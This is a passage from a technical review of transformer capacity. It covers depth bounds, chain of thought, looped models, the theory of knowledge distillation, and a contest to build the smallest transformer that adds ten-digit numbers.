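The prompt describes the functions in reverse order and puts the question last, so the tokens that describe f_L can't receive information about the earlier results. A transformer with L + 1 layers can do this task with a number of parameters that grows only as a power of log n, where n is the length of the prompt. With L layers, the product Hdp has to grow as a power of n. Unlike earlier limits for transformers with several layers, this theorem doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

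However, the power of n is so small that the theorem doesn't rule out any two-layer transformer that anyone could build. It rules out an L-layer transformer only if Hdp is at most n^(1/2^(4L)), and for two layers the exponent is 1/256. With 12 heads, d = 64 and 16-bit precision, Hdp is 12,288, so the theorem applies only to prompts of at least 12,288²⁵⁶ tokens, or about 10^1047.

### When a few more layers are enough

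The reverse order of the functions makes Chen and colleagues' task unusually demanding. Many tasks with k sequential steps need only about log k layers. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) study one such task. A model starts at the last letter of a string. In each hop, it finds the most recent earlier occurrence of its current letter and moves to the letter after that occurrence. It has to name the letter it reaches after k hops. They prove that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough. Once every position has found the place one hop back, it can look up where the hop from that place leads, which is two hops back. The next layer doubles this to four hops, and so on.

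Sanford and colleagues also trained small transformers on strings of 100 letters. Those with four layers learned up to 4 hops, those with five up to 8, and those with six up to 16, as the formula predicts. The trained networks' attention patterns resembled those in the proof. Their proof that fewer layers are not enough is weaker, because it assumes that the network's width is limited and that an unproved conjecture about parallel computers is true.

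*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves similar results for two broader tasks. These are recognising regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check as it reads a string, and deciding whether a path connects two points of a graph. Both take a number of layers proportional to log n, because a network can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine those results in pairs, until one result remains. Under standard conjectures, a transformer with a fixed number of layers would need a width that grows faster than any power of n to do these tasks.

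They tested the first task by training transformers to track the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements, and measured the longest series on which each model was at least 95 percent accurate. In fits to the results, doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers, while doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven rearrangements. According to these fits, a model of width 512 handles about 23 rearrangements with 6 layers and about 310 with 24. Training failure could explain part of the difference, but the pattern agrees with the proofs.

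### Growth rates and particular models

Most of these theorems describe how a model's size must grow as inputs get longer, so they may not establish what a particular model can do. For example, Peng and colleagues show that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can find paths in arbitrarily large graphs, if a widely believed conjecture about computer memory is true. But Merrill and Sabharwal's construction solves the problem for graphs of up to 128 points with 32 layers, a common depth for a model of about 7 billion parameters, though it also needs about 2.1 million blank tokens as working space. The impossibility result doesn't give the graph size at which a 32-layer model starts to fail.

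Constructions, by contrast, can overstate how many layers a task needs. Merrill and Sabharwal's general recipe for regular languages uses 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers. For a series of 310 rearrangements, that is 41 layers, but according to their fit, trained models handle this length with 24 layers at 95 percent accuracy.

A bound can prove that a particular model lacks the capacity for a task only if it has explicit constants and applies at the model's actual size. The one-layer composition bound meets both conditions. The theorem for L layers also has an explicit constant, but it applies only at unrealistic sizes.

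### Minimum attention rank

These bounds also concern artificial tasks, and a measure that worked for any task would be more useful. *The Entropic Bound for Transformers* (Yoon, 2026) proposes one, the minimum attention rank. An attention head's scores depend on Q and K only through the matrix M = QᵀK, whose rank is the number of independent features the head uses to compare tokens. A task's minimum attention rank is the lowest rank of M with which an attention layer can do the task to a stated accuracy.

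Yoon tested the idea with artificial teachers, each a single attention layer whose matrix had a known rank between 1 and 8. Students of at least the teacher's rank matched it up to the noise in the data, while students of lower rank did worse. With a teacher of rank 4, a rank-3 student's error exceeded the noise level of 1.28 by 2.32, while a rank-4 student's error was essentially at the noise level. Students with no limit on their rank reached an effective rank close to the teacher's.

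The measure failed on real text. Yoon trained small transformers on six collections, including English prose, Python code and music notation, and compared the rank predicted from each collection with the rank of the trained attention matrices. The correlation was slightly negative, at −0.27. The measured rank mostly reflected how well the model had fitted the text, and its correlation with final loss was −0.79.

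So far, the measure works only for tasks generated by an attention layer of known rank. Yoon has a proof only for a simpler linear model, in which the weights that mix the tokens are the same for every input. The measure also doesn't account for depth. If a single attention layer can't do a task at any rank, the task has no minimum attention rank. This happened in one of Yoon's experiments, where a student with an unrestricted matrix failed on a task from the linear model.

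### Writing down intermediate steps

Writing out intermediate steps can make up for missing layers. A language model that writes a chain of thought runs all its layers again for every token, and each run can use the results written so far. To answer the question about John's mother, a one-layer model can first write "Helen" and then look up Helen's profession. The number of sequential steps therefore grows with the length of the text without adding parameters.

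Chen and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer that writes out L steps can compose L functions with a number of parameters that grows only as a power of log n, whereas an L-layer transformer that answers directly needs a number that grows as a power of n. They also cite earlier proofs that a transformer can simulate any polynomial-time algorithm if it may write enough steps.

The number of written steps can be large, though, because each step adds only one token, while a layer updates every position in parallel. Sanford and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer needs at least k written tokens for k hops unless it is very wide, whereas about log k layers are enough without any writing. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a number of written steps proportional to log n adds essentially nothing to what a transformer of fixed depth can compute. There are only polynomially many texts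 of that length, so a shallow circuit could check them all at once.

A small model also has to learn to write a suitable chain of thought, which these theorems don't guarantee.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer passes its vectors through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. Two layers looped six times perform as many sequential steps as twelve layers but have only the parameters of two. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) proves that one layer looped ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 times can do the k-hop task, and that m loops can reproduce m steps of another transformer's chain of thought.

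Looping saves parameters only if the task repeats the same kind of step. Saunshi and colleagues show that a single looped layer can simulate any transformer, but if that transformer has R different layers, the looped layer needs about R times as many heads and feedforward units. It has to contain all R layers and select the right one on each pass.

Their experiments compare a looped network with two others, one with the same parameters but no looping and one with the same depth but separate parameters for each layer. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison on arithmetic expressions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

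| Task | Few layers, no looping | Same layers, looped | Full depth, separate layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 three-digit numbers | 0.0 (1 layer) | 99.6 (12 loops) | 100.0 (12 layers) | Saunshi and colleagues |
| Following 32 hops | 49.0 (1 layer) | 99.5 (6 loops) | 99.6 (6 layers) | Saunshi and colleagues |
| Arithmetic modulo 23 with 24 operations | 7.5 (2 layers) | 78.0 (6 loops) | 34.8 (12 layers) | Zhu and colleagues |
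| Language model: simple reasoning puzzles | 19.4 (4 layers) | 56.9 (6 loops) | 47.5 (24 layers) | Saunshi and colleagues |
| Language model: factual questions from memory | 1.8 (4 layers) | 6.7 (6 loops) | 11.2 (24 layers) | Saunshi and colleagues |

The arithmetic result also shows that having enough capacity doesn't guarantee that training will find a good solution. A twelve-layer network can represent everything that two layers looped six times can, since its layers could repeat the same two sets of parameters. But it scored 34.8 percent, while the looped network scored 78.0 percent. Part of the benefit of looping is therefore that it makes good solutions easier to find.

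Zhu and colleagues also trained a family of looped language models, called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens. With four loops, the models of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters match ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. The ordinary models come from other developers and had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looping. Adding loops beyond the four used in training doesn't keep improving the models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the smaller model scored 41 percent with one loop, 67 percent with four and 64 percent with eight. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the reasoning version of the larger model scored 65 percent with four loops and 39 percent with eight.

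Looping doesn't increase storage capacity. Zhu and colleagues trained networks of 1 to 40 million parameters on invented biographies of up to 500,000 people and measured how much each network had memorised. With one loop or four, the networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. Repeating a layer doesn't increase the number of possible parameter settings, so the counting bound stays the same. Looping improved recall somewhat in Saunshi and colleagues' language models, perhaps because answering a factual question also takes computation to interpret the question and find the fact. But the looped model closed only about half of the gap to the 24-layer model on recall, while it outperformed that model on the reasoning puzzles.

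## Theory of distillation: what a teacher's signal can add

If a network has too few bits or layers for a task, no training method can fix that, but a teacher can help the network get closer to the best function it can compute. The teacher's outputs are less noisy than ordinary labels and contain more information per example, and its weights and activations can show how it computes its answers.

### Less noisy targets

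Suppose that of all the animals that look exactly like the one in a photograph, 70 percent are wolves and 30 percent are huskies. If a dataset contains the photograph once, the student learns from a single label, either "wolf" or "husky". In *A statistical perspective on distillation*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) consider an ideal "Bayes teacher" that instead supplies the true probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3.

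If a student gives "wolf" a probability of 0.7, its loss on this photograph with ordinary labels is 0.36 in 70 percent of cases and 1.20 in the rest, an average of 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.39. With the Bayes teacher, the loss is always 0.61. For any student, the Bayes teacher removes the noise without changing the expected loss. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out that this follows from the law of total variance, and that it doesn't explain why the student's accuracy should improve.

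Real teachers only approximate the true probabilities, so they reduce the noise but add errors of their own. In the experiments of *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026), students reached higher accuracy when their teacher's probabilities were closer to the true ones, and the students' accuracy fluctuated less near the end of training. If the teacher's answers are random, averaging several of them also helps. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) shows that in linear regression, averaging k answers per input divides the noise variance by k.

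In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) study how less noise in the targets affects a student with fewer parameters than its teacher. Their models are generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, and the student sees only some of the teacher's input features. They prove that the student converges to the same parameters whether it trains on the labels or on the teacher's predictions. For each feature the student sees, its optimum depends on the targets only through the sum of target times feature over the training examples. Fitting the teacher makes these sums the same for its predictions as for the labels.

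For example, let y = x₁ + x₂ + noise, where x₁ and x₂ are independent with variance 1 and the noise has variance 4. The teacher predicts x₁ + x₂, and the student's only input is x₁. The student's best weight on x₁ is 1. After t training steps, the variance of its averaged weight is about 5/t with labels and 1/t with the teacher's predictions, so distillation needs a fifth as many examples to reach the same variance. In both cases the student can't use x₂, so even at the best weight its mean squared error relative to the teacher is 1.

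Xie and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models on sets of text that varied in predictability. With distillation from a medium-sized GPT-2, the models reached a given loss in fewer steps on every set, and the reduction was largest on the least predictable text. But their proofs cover only simple models in which training reliably finds the optimum. Training a deep network can lead to many different solutions, so a teacher may also improve the final result, as when soft labels halved the errors of Hinton and colleagues' digit classifier.

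*A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reviews how the teacher's output can also be used as a Bayesian prior. A prior makes some settings of the student's parameters more probable than others, but it doesn't add new settings.

### More information per example

Less noise can't be the whole explanation, because distillation also helps when the labels contain no noise. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, make this point and study a case where the benefit comes from the information in each soft label. Teacher and student are both linear classifiers with d weights, and the teacher's soft label for an input x is y = σ(w*·x), where w* is its weight vector and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The student can in effect undo σ:

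ln(y/(1 − y)) = w*·x.

Each soft label therefore gives one linear equation for the d unknown weights, while an ordinary label shows only whether w*·x is positive. Phuong and Lampert prove that gradient descent from zero recovers the teacher exactly from d examples if the inputs come from a continuous distribution.

They also bound the disagreement between student and teacher when there are fewer than d examples. Suppose that no input lies within 15 degrees of the teacher's decision boundary, and that 10 percent of inputs lie within 15 degrees of the line along its weight vector. After n examples, the expected disagreement is at most 0.9ⁿ, or about 0.5 percent for n = 50. Here the student has the same form as the teacher, so capacity is not an obstacle.

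A teacher can also pass on information that the student never receives as input. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a student that must classify biopsy images, each accompanied during training by an oncologist's written report. The paper's method, generalised distillation, trains a teacher on the reports, computes its soft labels, and trains the student to predict both the true labels and the soft labels from the images alone.

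Their explanation of why this works compares two bounds on the student's error, measured relative to the true function. With n examples, and up to constant factors, these are

- from labels alone: Cₛ/√n + εₛ
- from a teacher: (Cₛ + Cₜ)/n^α + εₗ + εₜ, with α between ½ and 1.

Cₛ and Cₜ measure the capacity of the student and the teacher. The ε terms are approximation errors: εₛ and εₜ are the student's and the teacher's errors relative to the true function, and εₗ is the student's error relative to the teacher. If α is 1, a thousand examples can be as useful as a million would be if α were ½. Lopez-Paz and colleagues argue that α should exceed ½ because soft labels contain more information, but they assume this rather than prove it.

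They also suggest that a teacher helps when εₛ is much larger than εₗ + εₜ. But εₛ can't exceed that sum if each term is the smallest error possible. Suppose the true function has an error of 2 percent, the best teacher 5 percent and the best student 20 percent. Then εₜ is 3 points, εₗ is 15 and εₛ is 18, which is exactly the sum of the other two. The student's lowest possible error is 20 percent with or without a teacher, though a teacher can help it reach that error with fewer examples.

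### PAC-distillation

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, gives a general definition of successful distillation. It adapts PAC-learning ("probably approximately correct"), the standard mathematical account of learning from examples. Let F be the source class, the set of possible teachers, and let G be the target class, the set of functions the student can compute. For inputs drawn from a distribution D, the error of a student g relative to a teacher f is

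error(g) = P[g(x) ≠ f(x)].

An algorithm A receives n random inputs S and the teacher f itself, including its weights. It (ε, δ)-distils F into G if, for every teacher f in F and every distribution D,

P[error(A(S, f)) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

In PAC-learning, the algorithm receives only the n inputs and their labels f(x). A distillation algorithm can compute these labels itself, so distillation is never harder than PAC-learning.

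Learning a function from a trained network can be far easier than learning it from examples. Suppose a function of 1,000 binary inputs depends on only five of them. Researchers conjecture that finding it from noisy examples takes on the order of 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵ operations. If a trained network already computes the function, an algorithm that chooses which inputs to query can extract it from the network in a few hundred queries, ignoring constant factors.

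Access to the teacher's internal activations helps further. Boix-Adserà considers networks that have learned a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that leads to an answer. If a standard conjecture about computational difficulty holds, queries alone aren't enough to extract the tree efficiently in general. But if every partial path through the tree, such as "x₃ is true and x₇ is false", corresponds to a weighted sum of the network's activations, an algorithm can test which paths the network represents and recover the tree. For uniformly random inputs, the time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. There is evidence that trained networks often represent features this way, but the proof requires it for every step of the tree.

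Distillation may also need very few inputs. If F is perfectly distillable into G, meaning that an algorithm exists for every positive error ε and failure probability δ, then ⌈ln(1/δ)/ε⌉ inputs are enough when the set of possible inputs is countable. For an error of at most 1 percent with 95 percent probability, 300 inputs are enough, regardless of the size of either class. The theorem doesn't limit the computing time.

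However, Boix-Adserà proves that if there are finitely many possible inputs, perfect distillability requires G to contain every function in F. This is because the distribution D could be uniform over all N inputs, in which case an error below 1/N means no errors. A digital network with a fixed input size has finitely many possible inputs, so the guarantee covers only students that could already represent every teacher in the class. In the extreme case where the teacher always answers 0 and the only available student always answers 1, no number of samples helps.

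A second definition, agnostic distillation, covers students that can't match the teacher. It requires an error within ε of the lowest error any student in G can achieve. Even this can take many samples. In one of Boix-Adserà's examples, the teacher answers 0 to everything, and the inputs come in m pairs. Every available student wrongly answers 1 on exactly one input in each pair. The best student errs on the rarer input of each pair, and the algorithm can learn which input is rarer only from samples. For ε up to 0.01, meeting the definition takes at least m/(20,000ε²) samples. With a billion pairs and ε = 0.01, that is 500 million samples, even though the algorithm knows the teacher completely.

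### A student confined to a subspace

Dang and colleagues describe a low-capacity student more concretely. Teacher and student are again linear classifiers, but the student's weights must stay in a subspace U of the teacher's weight space. If the student starts from weights w₀, then by their second theorem training takes it to

w₀ + Q(w* − w₀),

This has the same form as their result for an unrestricted student, except that Q projects onto the span of the training inputs after those inputs have been projected onto U. They conclude that the student learns only the part of the teacher's knowledge that lies in U and is visible in the data.

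The formula isn't correct in general. Suppose the teacher's weights are (1, 1) and the student starts at zero and can use only the first weight. If the only training input is (1, 1), the teacher's score is 2, and training takes the student's weights to (2, 0), which match that score. The formula gives (1, 0). The proof projects the inputs onto U but treats the teacher's labels as if they had come from the projected inputs. This is valid only if the parts of the training inputs outside U don't affect the teacher's scores.

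The student's weights still never leave U. Within U, the student can substitute the features it has for those it lacks, but this works only while the two are correlated. It fails on the input (1, −1), where the teacher's score is 0 and the student's is 2.

Dang and colleagues also ran experiments with student language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Two larger models answered a set of mathematics questions, and the researchers built two training sets from the answers. For each question, one set used the answer to which the student assigned the highest probability before training, and the other used the answer with the lowest. They trained a separate copy of each student on each set and tested the copies on ten benchmarks. The table shows the number of benchmarks on which each choice did better.

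| Student parameters | After one pass: probable / improbable / tied | After five passes: probable / improbable / tied |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 1 |
| 3 billion | 10 / 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 / 0 |
| 4 billion | 10 / 0 / 0 | 6 / 3 / 1 |
| 7 billion | 8 / 0 / 2 | 3 / 6 / 1 |
| 8 billion | 9 / 1 / 0 | 1 / 9 / 0 |

Larger students eventually gained more from answers less like their own. The 1.5-billion-parameter model often fell into repetition after training on such answers. On one question it wrote "2023" over and over, while the 7-billion model completed the solution. This training also raised the probability that one of the teachers assigned to the 3- and 7-billion models' answers, but it had little effect on the probability assigned to the smallest model's.

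A capacity limit would produce this pattern, but so could a training failure. The students also differ in more than size, since they come from two generations of models and one had specialised training in mathematics. Each score is the best of several checkpoints, and some of the benchmarks are small.

### Imperfect teachers

A student can imitate its teacher well and still do the task badly if the teacher is wrong. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, study this with three small networks: a true function t₀, a teacher t and a student s. The true function depends on a hidden factor that the teacher can't represent. The student trains only on the teacher's outputs. Its imitation error is ½E[(t − s)²] and its true error is ½E[(t₀ − s)²]. The difference between them is

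true error − imitation error = ½E[(t₀ − t)²] + E[(t₀ − t)(t − s)].

The first term on the right is the teacher's own error. The second measures whether the student's departures from the teacher correct the teacher's mistakes or make them worse. If the student imitates the teacher perfectly, the second term is zero and the student's error equals the teacher's.

Hara and Hino prove that strengthening the missing factor steadily raises the true error but does not change the course of training or the imitation error. The second result follows almost immediately, because the student never sees the true function. The true error also rises faster when the true function has more hidden units. In their most complex case, with 12 hidden units in the true function and the strongest missing factor, the gap between the two errors was about 0.27 and hardly depended on the student's size. A student with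 a single hidden unit had an imitation error of about 0.34 in that case.

Comparing the two errors may help show whether to change the teacher or the student. A low imitation error with a high true error suggests that a better teacher is needed, while a high imitation error suggests that a larger student is needed. The second inference is less reliable because training failure can also cause a high imitation error, as it did for Stanton and colleagues' students, even though they had the same architecture as their teacher. Including true labels in the loss could give the student some information about the missing factor.

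### Forward and reverse KL

When a student can't match its teacher, the loss determines which errors it makes. The usual distillation loss minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(teacher‖student), which averages over the teacher's outputs and is large if the student gives a low probability to outputs the teacher often produces. The reverse KL divergence, KL(student‖teacher), averages over the student's outputs and is large if the student often produces outputs that the teacher rarely produces.

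Suppose the teacher's outputs are numbers with two equally likely peaks, one at −3 and one at +3, each a Gaussian (bell curve) with variance 1. The student is a single Gaussian with mean μ and variance v. Its forward KL divergence is

½ ln(2πv) + E[(x − μ)²]/(2v) − H(teacher),

where x follows the teacher's distribution. The minimum is at the teacher's own mean and variance, which are 0 and 1 + 3² = 10. The best student under forward KL is therefore a broad curve centred between the peaks, where the teacher's outputs are rare.

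Minimizing reverse KL puts the student close to one of the peaks. Near +3, the teacher's density is almost exactly half that of a Gaussian with mean 3 and variance 1, so a student with that mean and variance has a divergence of about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from missing the other peak.

| Student | Forward KL, in nats | Reverse KL, in nats | Outputs between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 10 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 25% |
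| Mean 3, variance 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 | 2% |

Only 2 percent of the teacher's outputs fall between −1 and 1.

The choice between forward and reverse KL can also affect accuracy. For the linear student of XOR, forward KL is lowest when the student gives every answer a probability of 0.5. Reverse KL is 0.83 nats for that student, but 0.75 nats for one that matches the teacher on three points and gets the fourth wrong.

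Forward KL is preferable when the student's probabilities themselves matter, as in forecasting, or when its outputs need to cover everything the teacher might produce. It is also easier to use, because training on text the teacher has written minimises it. When one good output is enough and a blend of two would be bad, as with a written solution to a mathematics problem, reverse KL is preferable. But the student may lose whole categories of answers, which matters if a user draws many attempts hoping one is right. Estimating reverse KL for whole texts also requires the student to write them and the teacher to score them, which is called on-policy distillation.

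## Tasks a small network can represent but training does not find

A network can represent a task if at least one setting of its parameters performs the task, whether or not training finds that setting. Failed training runs do not show that the network is too small, because they try only a tiny fraction of the possible settings. A network with 57 parameters of 32 bits each has 2^1,824 possible settings, and a training run of 60,000 steps tries about 60,000 of them. Even when every run fails, a person can prove that the network is large enough by working out the weights by hand, as in the two-unit network for XOR.

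### A contest to build the smallest adder

In early 2026 the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos started AdderBoard, a contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99 percent accuracy. The network must contain an attention layer and write its answer one digit at a time, and the code around it may not do any of the arithmetic. A test program checks each entry on 10,000 random additions and ten difficult ones. Because there are 10²⁰ possible pairs of numbers, a small network cannot store the answers and has to apply a rule.

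Papailiopoulos divides the task into three parts. The network has to align the digits by finding the two in the same column, which attention can do. It has to add them, which the feedforward layer can do. It also has to handle carries, because an adder that ignored them would be right only when every column sums to 9 or less, which happens in about 0.25 percent of random additions.

A network that writes the answer to an addition problem from right to left doesn't need a long chain of steps to handle carries, even though a carry in the first column can change every later digit. It only has to look back one column and compare the sum of that column's two digits with the digit it wrote there. Suppose that it is adding 658 and 767 and has written 5 for the units. The units digits add up to 15, which is 10 more than the written digit, so there must be a carry. In general, the sum of a column's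 two digits exceeds the written digit by 9 or 10 if the column produces a carry, and by 0 or −1 if it doesn't.

Papailiopoulos first gave the task to two AI coding agents. Claude Code trained a network with 6,080 parameters and Codex trained one with 1,644. Other contributors soon reduced the record for trained networks to 62. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reached 57 by starting from someone else's 242-parameter design and removing or sharing parameters in twelve steps. For example, it places the ten digits at equal distances along an arc of a circle, which takes three parameters, whereas a table with two numbers for each digit would take 20.

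Entries with hand-set weights became much smaller. The designer of one with 36 parameters explains it in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*. It writes the answer from left to right and never computes a carry:

1. The first layer gives each digit its place value. It uses a standard technique that reduces attention with distance, tuned so that each further position has a tenth of the weight, which produces the powers of ten.
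2. The second layer attends equally to all earlier positions and so averages the digits times their place values. The digits of the two inputs count as positive and those already written count as negative, so the result is proportional to the part of the sum still to be written.
3. The network compares this remainder with each possible next digit plus one half, and writes the digit that comes closest.

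For example, 7,650,676,663 + 149,460,439 = 7,800,137,102. After the network has written 07, the remainder is 800,137,102, or about 8.0014 in units of the next place. This is slightly closer to 8.5 (0.4986 away) than to 7.5 (0.5014 away), so the network writes 8. The network has to hold an 11-digit sum in a single number to make such fine distinctions. A 32-bit number keeps only about seven digits, so the network uses 64-bit numbers. Its designer doubts that training could find this solution, because its very large output scores would probably make training unstable, and almost nobody trains in 64-bit precision.

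By April 2026 another contributor had a hand-set entry with ten parameters. In *Infinity Machine*, Ganesan (2026) reports one with five, which an AI agent designed in eight minutes from the contest's rules. The network has a single attention layer and computes its carries from the digits it has already written.

| Entry | Parameters | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's first entry | 6,080 | Trained | 100% |
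| Codex's first entry | 1,644 | Trained | 99.04% |
| Best trained entry on AdderBoard, April 2026 | 62 | Trained | 100% |
| MicroAdder | 57 | Trained | 100% |
| Adder with 64-bit numbers | 36 | Hand-set | 100% |
| Best hand-set entry on AdderBoard, April 2026 | 10 | Hand-set | 100% |
| Ganesan's agent | 5 | Set by an AI agent | 100% |

An accuracy of 100 percent here means no errors in a test of 10,000 random additions. The true error rate is therefore unlikely to exceed 0.03 percent, well below the 1 percent that a 99 percent threshold allows.

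### What counts as a parameter

These totals depend heavily on the counting rules. AdderBoard counts a shared parameter once, however many times the network uses it. MicroAdder uses one set of ten weights for three purposes, a set of twelve for two and a set of five for three. Counting every use separately would raise its total from 57 to 99. AdderBoard also doesn't count positional encodings, the numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence, if they follow a fixed formula. It sets no limit on precision, so a 64-bit parameter counts the same as a 16-bit one.

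The 36-parameter adder's designer gives totals for the same basic approach that range from 95, if every non-zero weight counts, to about 12, under the most generous conventions and with some design changes. *TinyAdder*, a nine-parameter version, is pushing the rules, according to its designer. The investment firm Paradigm runs a similar contest with stricter counting. According to its *About the Addition Competition*, parameters count even if training never changes them. Under that rule MicroAdder would probably have 67 parameters, because it fixes ten numbers in advance.

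In a later session, Ganesan's agents lowered the parameter count to one by moving four of the five weights into the program code as constants. Ganesan then counted such constants as parameters, which brought the total back to five. A minimum number of parameters is therefore meaningful only for a given architecture and counting rule.

Zarechnev calls 36 to 40 parameters the "representational floor" for addition, because three existing hand-set adders were about that size, and calculates that training needs 1.43 times as many. A working network with 36 parameters doesn't prove that 35 are too few, so the later entries with ten and five parameters don't contradict any earlier result. Establishing a true floor would require proving that no smaller network can add, and the counting bound can't prove that for a single task.

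The ratio of parameter counts between trained and hand-set entries, which would now be 57 to 5, is also a poor measure of how much training misses, because the two networks have different architectures. Nobody has shown that MicroAdder's architecture could add with fewer parameters, or that training would fail on the five-parameter design.

### The same network with different training

The clearest evidence of training failure comes from runs that differ only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the training examples. When Zarechnev's network had 75 parameters, it learned to add with only about one seed in ten. The successful runs prove that the network can represent addition, so the other runs were training failures.

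Carries caused most of the difficulty. A carry travels through a column only if the column's digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. A carry that enters a column of a random addition therefore has a 1 in 100,000 chance of travelling through five columns in a row. To compensate, Zarechnev drew 30 percent of the early training examples from additions with many carries, and removed these once the network got more than 90 percent of digits right. This caused a cycle in which accuracy fell, the network got the difficult examples again until accuracy rose, and then they were removed again.

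Zarechnev then raised the share of these examples to 80 percent and reduced it to zero on a fixed schedule, regardless of accuracy. With this curriculum, all three seeds succeeded. The network had also changed slightly, from 75 parameters to 74, but it had not gained capacity that would explain the improvement.

Three seeds are enough to show an improvement, since all three would succeed only one time in a thousand at the old success rate. But they are too few to support Zarechnev's figure of 100 percent, because even a true rate of 30 percent would produce three successes about one time in 37. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of networks with about 12,000 parameters, estimates an uncertainty of 15 to 30 percentage points even with ten seeds. Zarechnev lists only one successful seed for the 57-parameter network.

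The length of training also matters. Zarechnev's networks typically got almost no complete answers right for the first 20,000 steps or more, then reached over 90 percent accuracy within a few thousand steps. This late, sudden jump is called grokking. In the 57-parameter network it came at step 44,000 of 60,000, so anyone who had stopped at step 40,000 could easily have concluded that the network was too small.

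Zarechnev makes a similar mistake about the feedforward layer. He concludes that detecting carries "genuinely requires" two hidden units there because networks with one failed to learn. The failed runs don't show that one is too few. In his own experiments, sharing one set of normalisation weights across the whole network failed at 170 parameters but worked at 74.

The spacing of the input can determine whether training succeeds. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a transformer with 4.8 million parameters reached 89 percent accuracy at multiplying multi-digit numbers when spaces separated the digits, and 1 percent when they didn't. The spaces contain no information about the answer, but they give the network more positions at which to compute, so part of the gain could come from added capacity. Still, the 1 percent result is weak evidence that the network had too few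 parameters.

### A teacher that reveals the relevant bits

A teacher can also repair a training failure. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a task called sparse parity. Each input consists of 100 random bits, written as +1 or −1. The right answer is the product of the bits in six fixed positions, which the network has to discover.

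A small network can easily represent this task. Let s be the sum of the six relevant bits and let r(z) = max(0, z), as in a ReLU network. Then the product of the six bits equals

1 − r(s + 6) + 2r(s + 4) − 2r(s + 2) + 2r(s) − 2r(s − 2) + 2r(s − 4).

This takes six hidden units, and the students had at least 100. It also takes little storage. There are about 1.19 billion ways to choose six bits from 100, so about 30 bits of information identify the right choice.

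Finding those six bits is hard because any five of them give no information about the answer. A network that has found only some of the relevant bits predicts the answer no better than one that has found none, so training has almost no signal to guide it. For small networks that learn from the labels alone, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as d^(k−1), or d^5 here, where d is the number of input bits and k is the number of relevant ones. Wider networks learn faster because their hidden units in effect search for the relevant bits in parallel.

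Panigrahi and colleagues trained a teacher with 50,000 hidden units for 20 million steps and saved a copy, or checkpoint, every 100,000 steps. They then trained some students with 100 hidden units on only the final teacher, and others on the checkpoints in order, a method called progressive distillation. The second group learned much faster, about as fast as a much wider network. The temperature was so low that the checkpoints' outputs were almost plain labels, so the benefit didn't come from soft probabilities.

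A single intermediate checkpoint was enough for a student to learn the task if it came from the right moment in the teacher's training. The teacher's accuracy stayed near 50 percent, the level of random guessing, for a long time and then rose sharply between about 9.7 and 10.8 million steps. Panigrahi and colleagues trained students on one checkpoint for a million steps and then on the final teacher. The student reached 100 percent accuracy with the checkpoint from 10.2 million steps, in the middle of the rise, but not with checkpoints from the beginning or end of the rise. Students with 1,000 hidden units gave similar results.

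The half-trained teacher helps because its mistakes usually make its answers correlate with the individual bits that matter. The correct answer has zero correlation with every individual bit, so a perfect teacher gives no such hint. Suppose a teacher has learned the formula above except for its last two terms, and answers with the sign of the result. It is wrong only when exactly five of the six relevant bits are +1, so it is right for 58 of the 64 combinations, or 91 percent. Its answers have a correlation of 0.125 with each of the six relevant bits and zero with each of the other 94. In a sample of 2,000 examples, the random error in such a correlation is only about 0.02, so the six relevant bits are easy to identify.

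In the teacher that Panigrahi and colleagues trained, the outputs correlated much more strongly with the six relevant bits than with the others while accuracy was rising, and these correlations faded as training continued. For a simplified form of training, they prove that a checkpoint at the right stage has correlations of at least order 1/k with the relevant bits. A student with m hidden units can detect these from on the order of k² log m examples. If the final teacher has a loss of ε, its correlations are at most of order ε, and detecting them takes at least about 1/ε² examples. A final teacher with lower loss is therefore less useful for finding the bits. The proof assumes a large batch at each step, whereas the experiments used one example per step.

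The students here have more than enough capacity for the task, so a capacity gap can arise even when the student isn't too small. Other researchers have tried to close such gaps with teacher assistants, which are networks of intermediate size, but here earlier versions of the same teacher were enough to close the gap.

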